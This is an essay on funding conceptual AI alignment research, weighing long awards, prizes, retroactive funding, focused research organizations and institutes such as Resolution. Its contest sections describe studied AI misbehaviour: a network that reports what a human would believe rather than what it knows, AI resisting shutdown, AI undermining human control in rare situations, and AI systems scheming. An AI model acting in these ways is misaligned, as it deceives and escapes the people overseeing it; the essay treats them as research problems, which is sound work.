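### If advanced AI comes soon

Some people in the field expect AI systems to surpass human researchers within a few years. If they are right, a five-year award may pay for work that is finished too late to matter, or that an AI could by then do in an afternoon.

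How much this should worry a funder depends on how soon human conceptual research is likely to stop being useful. If the chance of that is 20% each year, a result due in two years has a 64% chance of arriving in time, and one due in five years has a 33% chance. The five-year result would have to be worth about twice as much to justify the wait. If the yearly chance is 5%, it would have to be worth only 17% more.

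The objection applies mainly to research that produces nothing useful until the end. A five-year award doesn't oblige anyone to choose a five-year project. An investigator can publish a good argument in the first year and drop a topic as soon as a new model makes it irrelevant, whereas a grantee with agreed milestones has to renegotiate them first. Because the field changes so quickly, this freedom may be worth more to alignment researchers than it was to the biologists HHMI funded.

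A long award also costs less than it appears to if the funder can stop paying once the work has become pointless. If there is a 20% chance of that each year, and the funder pays at the start of each year, a five-year award would cost about 3.4 years' salary on average. The funder would need to define carefully when it can stop, though. If the contract lets it stop whenever "circumstances change", the researcher faces the same threat of early termination that discouraged exploration in Ederer and Manso's experiment.

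This objection applies more strongly to PhD fellowships than to awards for experienced researchers. A student who starts in 2027 may spend the first two years learning the field and finish in 2032. A funder that sees a good chance of very capable AI before then should prefer to fund people who can contribute now, even though this doesn't increase the number of such people. Most funders don't know when such systems will arrive, so they have reason to fund both.

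A funder could also use a rolling term. It might give a researcher three years of funding and add another year at each annual review. If a review went badly, the researcher would still have two years left. The funder would never be committed to more than three years at a time, and the researcher would never lose an income at short notice. The drawback is that there is a review every year, and a researcher who takes it too seriously may start preparing results for it.

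### Choosing people without a record to go on

HHMI can be lenient with the investigators it appoints because it selects them so carefully. They have long publication records in a field where other laboratories can check the results. Conceptual alignment research has few successes that everyone accepts, and many of the people a funder might support have worked on it for only a year or two.

*Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024) uses an economic model to explain why careful selection matters. A project may fail because the researcher took a risk or because they did very little, and the funder often can't tell which. Rewards that make people work harder therefore tend to discourage risk. Suppose 20% of grantees do nothing and always fail, while the rest work on risky projects and fail 70% of the time. About 26% of the failures then come from people who did nothing.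 If better selection reduces the share of grantees who do nothing to 5%, they account for only about 7% of failures, and a funder that forgives failure rewards far fewer of them.

But the usual evidence of merit can exclude the people a funder of conceptual work most wants. Veugelers and colleagues found that ERC applicants with a highly novel record were less likely to win than otherwise similar applicants, even though the ERC says it welcomes risk. Having highly cited papers helped, but the penalty for novelty remained among highly cited applicants. The penalty was larger for early-career applicants and, according to the published version, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (2025), for those outside the top host institutions. An independent theorist who posts on a forum would probably be at a disadvantage on both counts. *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems* similarly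 warns that choosing investigators by standard indicators may reinforce the advantages of already successful people.

A funder can start with a short award and extend it for researchers who do well. Suppose ten of 100 applicants can do excellent conceptual work, and the funder approves 80% of them but also 20% of the others. It would fund 26 people, only eight of them excellent. Five-year awards for all 26 would buy 130 years of work, 31% of it from excellent people. If the funder instead gave all 26 one year, judged them again with the same accuracy, and gave the ten or so who passed another four years, it would buy 66 years of work, 51% of it from excellent people.

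A second review after a year helps only if the funder can learn something new from that year's work. Wentworth's Alice would probably fail it because she had made no visible progress on a hard problem, while Bob would pass with his toy results. People who expect such a review will also choose problems that look good after a year, which is the behaviour a long award is supposed to prevent. HHMI avoids this by making its first review lenient, but it therefore saves less money from dropping people early.

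A funder can often learn about researchers before paying them anything, because many conceptual researchers have published their reasoning on forums for years, including replies to critics and ideas they later dropped. Reading a few of those pieces closely, as HHMI's reviewers read an investigator's five papers, takes much longer than counting publications but requires no trial year. This approach works only for people who have had time to write in public, so newcomers still need a small first grant. The funder could promise a second year to anyone who makes an honest attempt in the first, whatever they find.

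## Prizes for solutions and for past work

A funder that doubts its ability to pick promising theorists can wait and pay only for finished work. An inducement prize requires it to say beforehand what would count as a solution. It can leave the criterion vague for a recognition prize, but it needs judges who can recognize good work afterwards.

Prizes for solutions and prizes for past work both move the risk of failure from the funder to the researcher. Suppose a project costs a researcher $40,000 in lost salary and has a 10% chance of success. A grant would cover the salary whether or not the project succeeded. A prize would have to be worth $400,000 for the researcher to break even on average, and more if a rival might succeed first. Few people can take that risk without another income.

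The funder still risks rewarding work that people would have done anyway, or announcing a criterion that somebody meets without solving the problem the funder cared about.

### Medals, money and new topics

The Royal Agricultural Society of England held competitive trials at its annual shows and gave medals and cash for new technology. *Inducement prizes and innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012) matches the awards from 1839 to 1939 with patents. The prizes greatly increased entries and raised the quality of patents taken out at the time. The effect on patents was clearest when the Society chose categories by a strict rotation, which kept it from picking fields that were already booming and would have produced good patents without a prize.

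Medals were particularly effective. Some of the improvement came from inventors switching from other work, although the working-paper version of *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* had said that such switching could not explain the improvement.

*Prestige and Profit*, a study of several thousand prizes offered by the Royal Society of Arts between 1750 and 1850, is less encouraging. Inventors with a commercially valuable idea usually took out a patent and bypassed the prizes. This problem hardly arises in conceptual alignment research, because ideas such as a definition of agency can't be patented. But a good theorist may have a job offer from an AI company, which a small prize can't match. The agricultural evidence is also a weak guide to prizes for arguments, because judges of farm machinery could watch it work.

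Recognition prizes may influence people who don't win them. *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) covered more than 11,000 topics in 19 disciplines. It matched each topic associated with a prize to five others that had grown in the same way over the previous decade. In the five to ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics produced 40% more papers than their matches and gained 37% more newcomers. Growth was greater when the prize was specific to a discipline, carried money or rewarded recent research. Jin and colleagues found that funding did not account for the growth.

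The matching can't rule out that prize committees picked topics that were already about to grow. If the effect is real, it could help a field as small as conceptual alignment, but it would also give a few judges a lot of influence over what newcomers work on.

Winning a prize can also affect a researcher's later work. In *Prizes and Productivity*, Borjas and Doran (2013) compared winners of the Fields Medal, the top prize for mathematicians under 40, with similarly brilliant contenders. The two groups published at about the same rate until the year of the award. Afterwards, the medallists published less and spent more time on unfamiliar topics.

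Manso's model would predict roughly this for people who no longer have to prove themselves. A funder who wants exploration might accept the fall in publications, but the comparison doesn't show that the new topics led to anything important. A $5,000 prize for a forum post also doesn't provide the security that comes with the medal's lasting fame.

### The AI Alignment Prize

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev ran an early contest in the field, the AI Alignment Prize, with money from Paul Christiano. They invited "technical, philosophical and strategic ideas" posted publicly during each round and awarded prizes to the ones they thought best. In effect, the contest recognized work already done, although its deadlines gave people a reason to finish writing up their ideas.

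| Round | Entries | Prizes | Total paid | Average per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2017 | over 40 | 6 | $15,000 | about $375 |
| January–March 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| April–June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| July–December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

The average payment per entry rose more than fivefold while the number of entries fell by three-quarters, so money can't fully explain the decline. In the discussion under Mowshowitz and Slepnev's *Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners* (2019), Slepnev doubted that anyone would do good work just for a chance at $5,000, but he also blamed a lack of prestige and the novelty wearing off. Some readers said the winning entries had looked too polished to compete with. Slepnev proposed ending the prize, mainly because a project that wasn't growing was no fun to run.

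The prize produced some work that might not otherwise exist. Scott Garrabrant of MIRI won the first round with a taxonomy of the ways Goodhart's law can operate. He wrote in the comments on Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano's *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round* (2018) that his post had been 20% finished for months and would probably have stayed unfinished without the prize. A collaborator helped turn it into a paper soon afterwards.

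Vanessa Kosoy won the third round with an essay explaining a mathematical research agenda. Without the prize, Kosoy would probably have written it much later or not at all, because Kosoy was usually reluctant to publish anything without non-trivial theorems. This is a point in favour of prizes for conceptual work, since a prize that accepted informal arguments got a mathematician to explain why the mathematics mattered.

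Other winners had clearly been doing the work already. A long paper by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter won first prize in the second round, and a reader commenting on Mowshowitz and Slepnev's announcement (2018) asked what the prize had achieved by rewarding it. Someone who appears to be Christiano replied that if only work caused by the prize could win, every entrant would have to make it look as though the prize had caused theirs. The same commenter added that people who do good alignment research should have plenty of money in general. Both points are sensible, but on this view the prize is a small grant, made after the work is done, to people who were managing without one.

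Most winners seem to have had other support. Alexander Turner, for example, developed a method for limiting an AI's side effects by working on it perhaps 5 to 10 hours a week, while doing research on molecule design and finishing coursework. The method won $2,500 in the third round, and Turner's next method shared first place in the fourth. Slepnev concluded from such accounts that money might do more good as a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring. Mowshowitz promised to write up the lessons of the prize within a month, but apparently never did.

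### Eliciting latent knowledge

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded, tried to give entrants a clearer target. It chose the guarded-vault problem, in which developers want a network to report what it knows, not what a human viewer would believe. ARC had published a list of counterexamples, which describe features of a possible world that would make known training methods fail. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for any method that survived every counterexample on the list, and up to $50,000 for a new method that seemed especially promising or took a new idea to break.

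Sam Marks, for example, proposed penalizing networks whose answers change sharply when the world has barely changed. A thief might put a screen in front of the camera, and do so faster on each attempt. The camera catches the movement the first nine times. On the tenth, the screen goes up between two frames and the picture looks normal. An honest network would give almost the same report about the ninth and tenth attempts, but one that imitates a human viewer would switch abruptly from "stolen" to "safe".

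ARC's counterexample was a network that represents the world as sentences. Adding the word "not" to one of them changes little inside the network but can reverse the sentence's meaning. Honest answers would then have to change sharply too, and the penalty could favour dishonest ones. ARC made this objection without an experiment, and a reader can follow and dispute each step. But even if a method survived every objection so far, somebody could still think of one that defeats it.

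The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 prize. Most proposals explored approaches that ARC had already considered, although several contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to it. Even with a published list, ARC had to make "many fuzzy judgment calls", and its standards differed slightly between the two halves of the contest. It warned that not winning a prize was not a consistent sign that a proposal had little value.

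If each proposal took 25 hours, entrants worked a total of about 4,900 hours and earned an average of $56 an hour. A funder would find that cheap for skilled work, but 141 of the proposals won no money.

ARC also wanted to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, and the contest may have done better at that. By 2026, prize winner Jacob Hilton was working at ARC and helping to run its next contest. But this is only one case, and he might have joined ARC without the prize. ARC later described its earlier prizes as "more pedagogical or less central" to its research.

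### Goal misgeneralization and shutdown

The organizers of the 2022–23 AI Alignment Awards, which Open Philanthropy funded, asked newcomers for 500-word proposals on two questions. One was how to prevent or detect goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The other was how to build an AI that lets people shut it down. Junior researchers screened the entries, and Nate Soares of MIRI, Richard Ngo and John Wentworth judged the final round.

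Commenters on *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* criticized the judging panel. One said the four judges then listed had only one first-author paper at a top machine-learning conference between them. Another, who worked on corrigibility (an AI's willingness to accept correction), wondered how less radical proposals would fare with Soares and Wentworth, who both thought alignment needed a scientific revolution. The organizers replied that these judges were among the few people who had thought hard about the contest's two problems. They added that they would have preferred precise grading criteria, but didn't think anyone had defined the problems well enough to write them.

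*Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (Akash, 2023) announced seven winners from 118 submissions, with prizes of $5,000 to $16,000. The organizers had advertised prizes of up to $100,000. Wentworth wrote that one entry, which won $11,000, showed an unusually strong grasp of part of the problem but that its proposal "isn't particularly promising". A prize like this identifies a promising person more than a promising idea, and finding promising people was one of the organizers' stated aims.

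In the shutdown contest, the two largest prizes went to entries that proved theorems. Elliott Thornley, who won $16,000, showed that the shutdown problem arises under weaker assumptions than earlier work had used, and proposed training agents to lack certain preferences. Thornley later developed the idea in a philosophy journal and, with colleagues, tested it on simple artificial agents. These may have been the best entries, but theorems are also the easiest for judges to agree on.

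Open Philanthropy ran a broader contest in 2023 for arguments that might change its views about when transformative AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. The contest received 135 submissions and paid the winners $225,000 (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). A funder can later judge whether entries met this criterion by checking whether its estimates or grants changed.

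Nobody appears to have reported publicly how many newcomers who entered these contests stayed in the field, or how many winning ideas other researchers used. A fairly cheap study could ask people who narrowly won an ELK prize and people who got an honourable mention what they had worked on since, and compare the two groups. The groups would be small, but the answers would be more useful than the number of entries.

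### From a question to a conjecture

Mathematicians can run inducement prizes with far less argument over whether a solution qualifies. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven Millennium Prize problems. The official description of the fluid flow problem lists four exact statements, and a proof of any of them qualifies. Experts still have to check the proof, and the institute waits two years to see whether mathematicians accept it. But judges have no reason to reject a correct solution because they find the problem dull.

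AI systems now contribute proofs to research mathematics, and people can check those proofs by the same standard as any others. This should make bounties on conjectures more attractive to alignment funders, because more solvers are available and some cost little to use. The choice of conjecture also becomes more important, since it accounts for most of the value if a proof costs only a few thousand dollars.

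Maximilian Snyder's $11,000 entry in the shutdown contest shows how a conceptual question can be made exact. Snyder considered an AI that pursues some goal but is indifferent to whether anyone shuts it down, and set out two conditions that seem reasonable. Under "sane pure bets", if two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the AI prefers the one with the higher expected value. Under "weak indifference", if one action is better than another both when shutdown happens and when it doesn't, the AI prefers it, however the two actions affect the chance of shutdown.

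An AI with consistent preferences can't satisfy both. These invented numbers show why.

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Value if shut down | Value if not | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |

Sane pure bets makes the AI prefer A to B, because the two options carry the same chance of shutdown and A has the higher expected value. Weak indifference makes it prefer B to C, because B is better whether or not shutdown happens. By the same reasoning, it prefers C to D and D to A, so its preferences form a cycle.

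Soares expected the result to help analyse proposals, since anyone with a solution now has to say which condition it drops. But the proof can't show which condition a safe AI should drop, or whether a trained neural network has preferences of this kind. Thornley's theorems have the same limit. The case for dropping one particular assumption is a philosophical argument, and the judges had to assess it as one.

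Questions about whether several desirable properties can hold together, or whether one procedure always performs at least as well as another, often make good conjectures. It is much harder to write a conjecture that would settle what an agent is, or whether today's evidence applies to much stronger systems. A funder who pays only for proofs may therefore get many impossibility results but little work on whether they matter.

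ARC has since turned part of a conceptual worry into something it can score. The worry is that an AI would undermine human control in some unusual situation that testers might never try. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Random testing would need around 10¹⁸ trials to see it once, but someone who understood that the conditions were independent could estimate each probability from a few million samples and multiply them. According to a summary of ARC's *Competing with sampling*, ARC conjectures that, given enough information about a model's structure, some method based on understanding it does at least as well as random sampling.

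In 2026 ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd created a competition on a small part of this. Entrants wrote a program that takes the weights of a randomly generated network and estimates its average output on random inputs. AIcrowd scored each program by its squared error, lowering the error score for programs that used less computation, and planned to base the final ranking on networks that no entrant had seen. The prizes totaled more than $150,000.

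To get a clear score, the contest simplifies the original concern, which was rare behaviour in trained networks. It measures average behaviour instead, and it uses random networks, which have learned nothing. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* openly describes this as a bet that ARC can start with random networks and then adapt the methods to each step of training. If the bet fails, the winning program may perform its task very well but have no practical use.

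Entrants could also score well without giving ARC what it hoped for. ARC warned at the start that they could cheat the tool that counted their computation. For the second phase, which closed on 17 October 2026, AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) banned all computation outside that tool. An entry could also do well honestly by using sampling, which ARC had expected the best possible methods to avoid. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes an entry that takes 75% of its estimate from analysing the weights and 25% from random sampling adjusted to reduce noise, and reduces the error by about a quarter compared with a baseline.

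ARC had prepared for this by adding a recognition prize. The plan for the final phase set aside $80,000 for the best scores and $20,000 for the best algorithmic idea. Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) explains that ARC would choose the idea at its discretion, based on how much it improved understanding, and would probably start with the write-ups of the highest-scoring entries. The scores narrow down what the judges have to read, but the judges can pass over a high-scoring entry that teaches them nothing. A funder whose problem is harder to measure would probably want to put more of the money into the discretionary prize.

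Funders can also pay people to write the criterion. The Center for AI Safety offered $250,000 in its SafeBench competition for new safety benchmarks, including three first prizes of $50,000. A similar contest could reward people for stating a conjecture precisely and arguing for its relevance. Funders could then offer a separate bounty for settling the conjecture. The bounty should pay for a disproof as well as a proof, or few people will look for counterexamples.

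### Retroactive funding

Beyond running single contests, a funder can make it known that it will keep paying for work that turns out to be valuable. Alignment funders have made a few such payments. ARC gave $11,000 to four people who had proposed ELK strategies before its contest began, and Open Philanthropy gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute alongside its 2023 contest. The Corrigibility Research Fund has spent a similar sum on prizes for existing work. An unexpected payment can't have influenced the work it rewards, so its main effect depends on whether people believe more will follow. One commenter on the AI Alignment Prize suggested organizers commit to several rounds in advance, so somebody could plan a six-month project around them.

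Most researchers can't support themselves on the chance of a later reward. Impact certificates are supposed to solve this by letting a researcher sell an investor the right to any retroactive payment. The researcher gets money now, and the investor bears the risk. If a theorist needs $50,000 and there is a 10% chance that a funder will eventually value the work, the investor needs a payment of $500,000 in the successful case to break even on average. If the payment takes ten years to arrive and the investor wants a 10% annual return, it has to be about $1.3 million. Late recognition therefore makes conceptual research expensive to fund this way, even if the eventual judges are good.

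Investors would also have to predict those judges' opinions, and might steer researchers towards whatever the judges already like. They would have little reason to worry about harm, since an investor in research that accidentally makes AI more dangerous loses only the purchase price. Paul Christiano and the researcher Katja Grace bought a few certificates for past charitable projects in 2015, but purchases on that scale can't show whether investors would support a theorist for years.

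Certificates also require someone to decide who owns an idea. In a comment on *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, one winner of ARC's retroactive prizes estimated that an earlier remark by Scott Viteri had doubled the winner's chance of having the winning idea. The winner divided the credit using the Shapley value, which averages what each person adds over every order in which they could have contributed. Viteri's remark would have added nothing if it were counted first and half the value if it were counted after the winner's contribution, for an average of a quarter. The winner asked ARC to give Viteri 25% of the prize, and believed that ARC did. The sum at stake was at most $5,000, and people might be less generous with a certificate worth $500,000.

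## Focused research organizations and dedicated institutes

A funder can pay a whole team's salaries for several years, so that researchers don't carry the risk of failure as they do with prizes. The team can be a focused research organization, with something definite to build and a date to disband, or a dedicated institute that gathers good people around a broad problem with no planned end.

### A team with an end date

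Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques proposed the focused research organization (FRO) in a 2020 policy memo. They thought science lacked many tools that no existing institution had a reason to build. University researchers advance by publishing, so few can spend five years on software or equipment for other people. A company could hire the engineers but would struggle to make money from tools it gave away. In *Focused Research Organizations*, Wu (2023) describes an FRO's products as public goods that are "neither profitable nor publishable".

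Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research in 2021 to launch such teams. They look for projects that need 10 to 30 full-time staff, $20 million to $50 million and three to seven years, according to their *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*. A project in the middle of those ranges would cost $350,000 per person per year, including equipment. Teams need to build tools that people use, but they don't have to publish papers. Each team plans from the start who will take over its tools, such as a permanent foundation, a government body or a company.

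Convergent began with specific numerical milestones, like those that the US defence research agency DARPA writes into its contracts, but found it hard to predict the right targets years ahead. Its teams now keep a fixed overall aim and revise their near-term goals several times a year. They also set points at which they may decide that the premise was wrong and stop. The Lean FRO, which develops software for writing and checking mathematical proofs, moved from yearly to six-month plans in September 2026 because its field was changing so quickly. Theorists are less sure than these teams of what they will produce, so funders shouldn't expect them to plan a year ahead either.

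### Convergent's record

Convergent Research has raised almost $400 million from more than 30 funders, including Coefficient Giving, and launched almost a dozen FROs. Marblestone described some of their results in *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, an interview with the Federation of American Scientists.

| Organization | What it is building | Reported result by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
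| Parallel Squared Technology Institute | Cheaper methods for measuring proteins | 27 times better cost-performance |
| EvE Bio | A map of which drugs act on which targets | The largest dataset of its kind |
| E11 Bio | An imaging system to cut the cost of brain mapping a hundredfold | New methods for mapping brain circuits |
| Forest Neurotech | Ultrasound devices that connect to the brain | Devices in human studies |
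| Lean FRO | Software for writing and checking proofs | Wide use in mathematics and by AI companies |

These are Convergent's own accounts, and some of the figures need careful interpretation. Marblestone and Gamick describe the protein result as a nearly 30-fold increase in the number of samples that can run in parallel, which isn't the same as a lower cost.

Lean is the best-known FRO success, and it shows how hard it is to tell what an FRO added. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) recounts that for several years only Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, and Sebastian Ullrich wrote its code. In 2021 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked Lean's users to check a difficult new proof, and their success made the software famous. That autumn, a donor gave Carnegie Mellon University $20 million for a Lean centre, and Convergent approached de Moura and Ullrich a week later.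 They started the FRO in 2023. A full-time team could improve the software much faster than two people. But mathematicians were already adopting Lean, and AI companies that wanted computer-checked proofs might have paid for its development anyway.

University of Glasgow's *Focused Research Organisations* (2025) announced a study, led by Gemma Milne, of the first British FRO teams. The study, in partnership with Convergent's UK branch, uses interviews and documents to examine how the teams form and which British rules hinder them. Times Higher Education's *UKRI urged to loosen funding rules for new research bodies* (2026) describes one such rule. UKRI, the country's main public research funder, requires newer organizations to show three years of audited accounts, by which time an FRO with a five-year life would have less than half of it left.

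Rodriques calls the model "still an experiment, or really many experiments". The Glasgow design has no comparison group, so it can't show whether these teams achieve more than a university group would with the same money. Nearly 100 applied to Convergent's British programme and five teams won places. A researcher could use the applicants who narrowly missed out as a comparison group, and see whether they found other ways to build their tools. Five teams are too few for a firm answer, but this would be a start.

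### The American government's X-Labs

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is trying the idea on a larger scale. It announced a programme called Tech Labs in December 2025, then launched it as X-Labs in May 2026, promising $1.5 billion over ten years. On 7 December 2026, NSF said it intended to fund seven initial teams, all working on scientific instruments. One is a Convergent project to map proteins and sugars inside tissue.

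The seven teams are entering a planning phase of nine to 12 months, for which the NSF solicitation allows up to $1.5 million each. NSF will then decide which of them may spend up to $50 million a year for two to three years. At that rate, $1.5 billion would pay for ten teams for three years. NSF pays a team only after it completes a milestone, but teams can ask to renegotiate their milestones.

By the second phase, teams must also control hiring, spending and research direction without a parent institution's approval. NSF has since made this test less definite. R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered* reported in July that a team could meet every listed condition and still fail on an unlisted one. NSF had also not yet written the criteria for choosing the second-phase teams. This flexibility may be sensible, but it makes it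 harder to decide whether to leave a secure job.

X-Labs differs from Convergent's model in what it aims to produce. NSF wants platforms that private investors will pay to expand, whereas Rodriques had urged the agency to support tools that might never make money. Neither model has much room for conceptual alignment research, because NSF excludes work on several branches of a field without a clear mission, and Marblestone advises founders not to propose merely to "investigate a question".

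An FRO could still build tools for conceptual researchers. For example, a team might write the field's main definitions and theorems in Lean, so that anyone who changed an assumption could see which results no longer held. For the shutdown theorems, researchers could use the software to see what follows from dropping each assumption, but they would have to decide for themselves which one to drop. Convergent is already considering FROs on controlling AI systems, and its British call invited proposals on mathematics for safe AI.

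### Institutes without a finish line

Rodriques distinguishes FROs from open-ended institutes, which gather talented people around a broad problem and leave more to chance. The Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge is a famous example of an open-ended institute. Britain's Medical Research Council began supporting its founders as a small unit in 1947 and has funded the laboratory ever since. Max Perutz began working on the structure of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, in 1937 and solved it about 22 years later. The laboratory's scientists have won a dozen Nobel Prizes, and its admirers credit steady funding, small groups and shared equipment.

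Perutz's problem took a very long time to solve, but it was well defined. X-ray measurements could show whether a proposed structure was right, and after a partial success in 1953 he knew the method would work. Someone who spends 22 years trying to define an agent may never get such evidence.

Copying an institute because it succeeded is also risky. Suppose 200 institutes offer steady funding, small groups and shared equipment, and five become famous. Someone who visited only those five would find the same features every time and might conclude that they cause breakthroughs, even though the other 195 had them too and got ordinary results. The laboratory also recruited some of the best scientists of its time and was lucky to begin when X-ray methods were about to reveal how living things work.

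The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford worked on a subject much closer to conceptual alignment. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, and its researchers helped establish the study of risks from advanced AI. By the institute's own account, Oxford's philosophy faculty froze its fundraising and hiring in 2020, and the university closed it in April 2024. The institute had willing donors, but it needed the faculty's permission to spend their money. NSF's independence test is meant to prevent this kind of problem.

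An open-ended institute also needs someone to decide when to stop, because it continues by default, whereas an FRO closes unless somebody makes a case for continuing. Continuing by default protects slow programmes and mistaken ones equally.

### Two small institutes on general support

Alignment donors have often given small institutes general support, usually for one to three years at a time. The institute chooses its own research, and the donor judges the whole organization when the grant runs out.

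MIRI relied on such money for years. Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000 in 2016 despite strong doubts about its research. In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years, partly because one machine-learning researcher had written a very favourable review of the paper on logical uncertainty by Garrabrant and colleagues.

General support also let MIRI change direction without asking anyone. It started a new line of research in 2017, kept most of it private, and announced at the end of 2020 that this work had largely failed. A project grant with milestones might have forced MIRI to report trouble sooner, but it might equally have pushed the researchers to produce something presentable and carry on. When MIRI turned to policy and public communication in 2024, the theorists still working there on the foundations of agency left to continue that work elsewhere.

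People draw different lessons from this history. MIRI's leaders concluded that too little time was left and now campaign for more. Sceptics of the theory think the programme drifted too far from the neural networks developers build. Resolution's founders observe that no theoretical non-profit has yet changed how developers train the largest models, and argue that small groups lack the engineering staff to do it. MIRI's record fits all three accounts. It also shows that an institute can admit failure without a deadline, though donors had to trust MIRI's leaders to recognise that failure.

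ARC has used its freedom differently. It began in 2021 with the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Its researchers then tried to formalize how someone can reason about a network's behaviour without a full proof, and eventually found a version of that problem narrow enough to score in a public contest. ARC also started a team to test what AI models could do. A grant for eliciting latent knowledge would probably not have covered that team, which became the independent non-profit METR in 2023. ARC's founder, Christiano, left for the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024, and ARC carried on.

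ARC has narrowed its question, which may be progress or may be the common drift towards whatever people can measure. A donor giving general support can't tell which from the budget, and has to ask whether an answer to the narrower question would still help with the original one.

### Resolution

Resolution aims to do alignment theory on a much larger scale. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus, an alignment non-profit, launched it in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, leads the research. Daniel Murfet, another founder, gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study what a network learns and when. The founders hope to have 40 to 80 full-time-equivalent staff within two years.

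They want better reasons to believe that a model which behaves well in tests will also behave well outside them. These could come from a better scientific understanding of deep learning, or from a proof that a training method makes unsafe behaviour very unlikely, given enough training and data. They don't expect to prove this for real neural networks, so they plan to prove it under simplifying assumptions and then move actual training closer to those assumptions. Most of the visible output will be mathematics and experiments, but much of the value depends on conceptual work, because somebody will have to judge how close is close enough.

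Resolution's structure is meant to keep the habits of a small group. A handful of research directors will each have substantial control over their area's direction, culture and hiring, and report to Irving. Possible areas include scalable oversight, learning theory and game theory (including the study of agents). The final list depends on which directors join.

The case for housing research areas together is that one area can often fill a gap in another. A game theorist might show that debate between AI systems has a safe equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither debater gains by changing alone. A learning theorist would then need to study whether training leads to those strategies, because the result is useless if it doesn't. Separate organizations might exchange such ideas every six months, which allows only six exchanges if superintelligence arrives in three years.

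### The bet on automated research

Resolution also expects AI systems to do much of the work. Its founders point to coding agents that can run experiments and models that have begun to produce new mathematics. They argue that theory makes automation more reliable, because a proof and an experiment can each expose errors the other misses.

Suppose 10% of the ideas an AI proposes are good, and an experiment passes 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. A third of the ideas that pass will then be good. If those ideas also face a theoretical check with the same error rates, and its errors are independent of the experiment's, 69% of the ideas that pass both will be good. But the errors may not be independent. For example, if the team has defined honesty badly, both checks may use the bad definition, and the second will add very little.

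The founders write that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that current models lack the judgement of the best human researchers. They add that any of their research bets could fail, that mistakes of judgement can be very hard to catch, and that automation may not work in time even if the AI systems aren't scheming against them. They hope that a problem noticed in one area will serve as a warning for the others. If they find only obstacles, they intend to say so loudly, which they think is easier from outside an AI company.

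### A grant with conditions on inputs

Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution in July 2026. Pirate Wires (2026) quotes Coefficient Giving's chief executive calling this "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". According to Resolution, $108 million is a base, and the other $52 million depends on hiring success and compute needs. The process took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation.

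The conditions concern what Resolution uses rather than what it discovers. Resolution doesn't have to prove a theorem by a certain date to release the $52 million, so a team can drop a bad question or report that a popular method won't work without risking that money. Resolution might not have that freedom under a milestone contract like NSF's. The base alone is $1.35 million to $2.7 million per planned employee, enough for several years of salaries and a lot of computing.

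However, Resolution could meet such conditions without learning anything. It could hire 60 capable people who spend three years on theorems with the wrong assumptions, and it would still have hired well and needed the computers. Counting hires could also give a director some reason to accept a doubtful candidate, if a larger team helps to release more money. The published terms don't say how Coefficient will judge hiring success, and it may well consider quality as well as numbers.

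Pressure for results will come from future fundraising instead. Resolution wants to raise at least ten times its initial target of $100 million to $150 million if it can show that partly automated research works. The easiest evidence to present will probably be a list of theorems and experiments that AI systems helped complete. Work on clarifying what those theorems should be about is harder to present to a donor. The multitask model would therefore predict some drift towards producing theorems and experiments, even with no such condition in the present grant.

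Coefficient could have started with a smaller grant. NSF gives its teams at most $1.5 million before deciding whether to fund them further, and Convergent wants ways to fund just enough work to test whether a full FRO is practical. But as with individual theorists, a trial year probably wouldn't show whether Resolution's theory applies to superintelligence, though it might show whether Resolution can recruit and whether its automation saves time. A small grant would also have made it harder to persuade senior people to leave secure jobs.

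### One large organization or many small ones

Large organizations have practical advantages. AI companies may refuse to share their most capable models with groups that can't protect them, and a large organization can use one security team for all its research areas. Those areas can also share tools for automated research instead of each building their own. Resolution's founders also expect a single organization to raise money more easily, though this may hurt groups competing with Resolution.

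The drawback is that groups in one organization may fail together. Suppose ten separate groups each have an independent 10% chance of an important success, which gives a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. Now suppose the ten work in one organization, and there is a 30% chance that something they share, such as a mistaken view of how developers will build advanced AI, makes them all fail. If each still has a 10% chance overall, the chance of at least one success falls to 55%. Working together would have to raise each group's overall chance to about 16% to restore the 65%. Good colleagues and better computers might do that, but it is a large improvement to assume.

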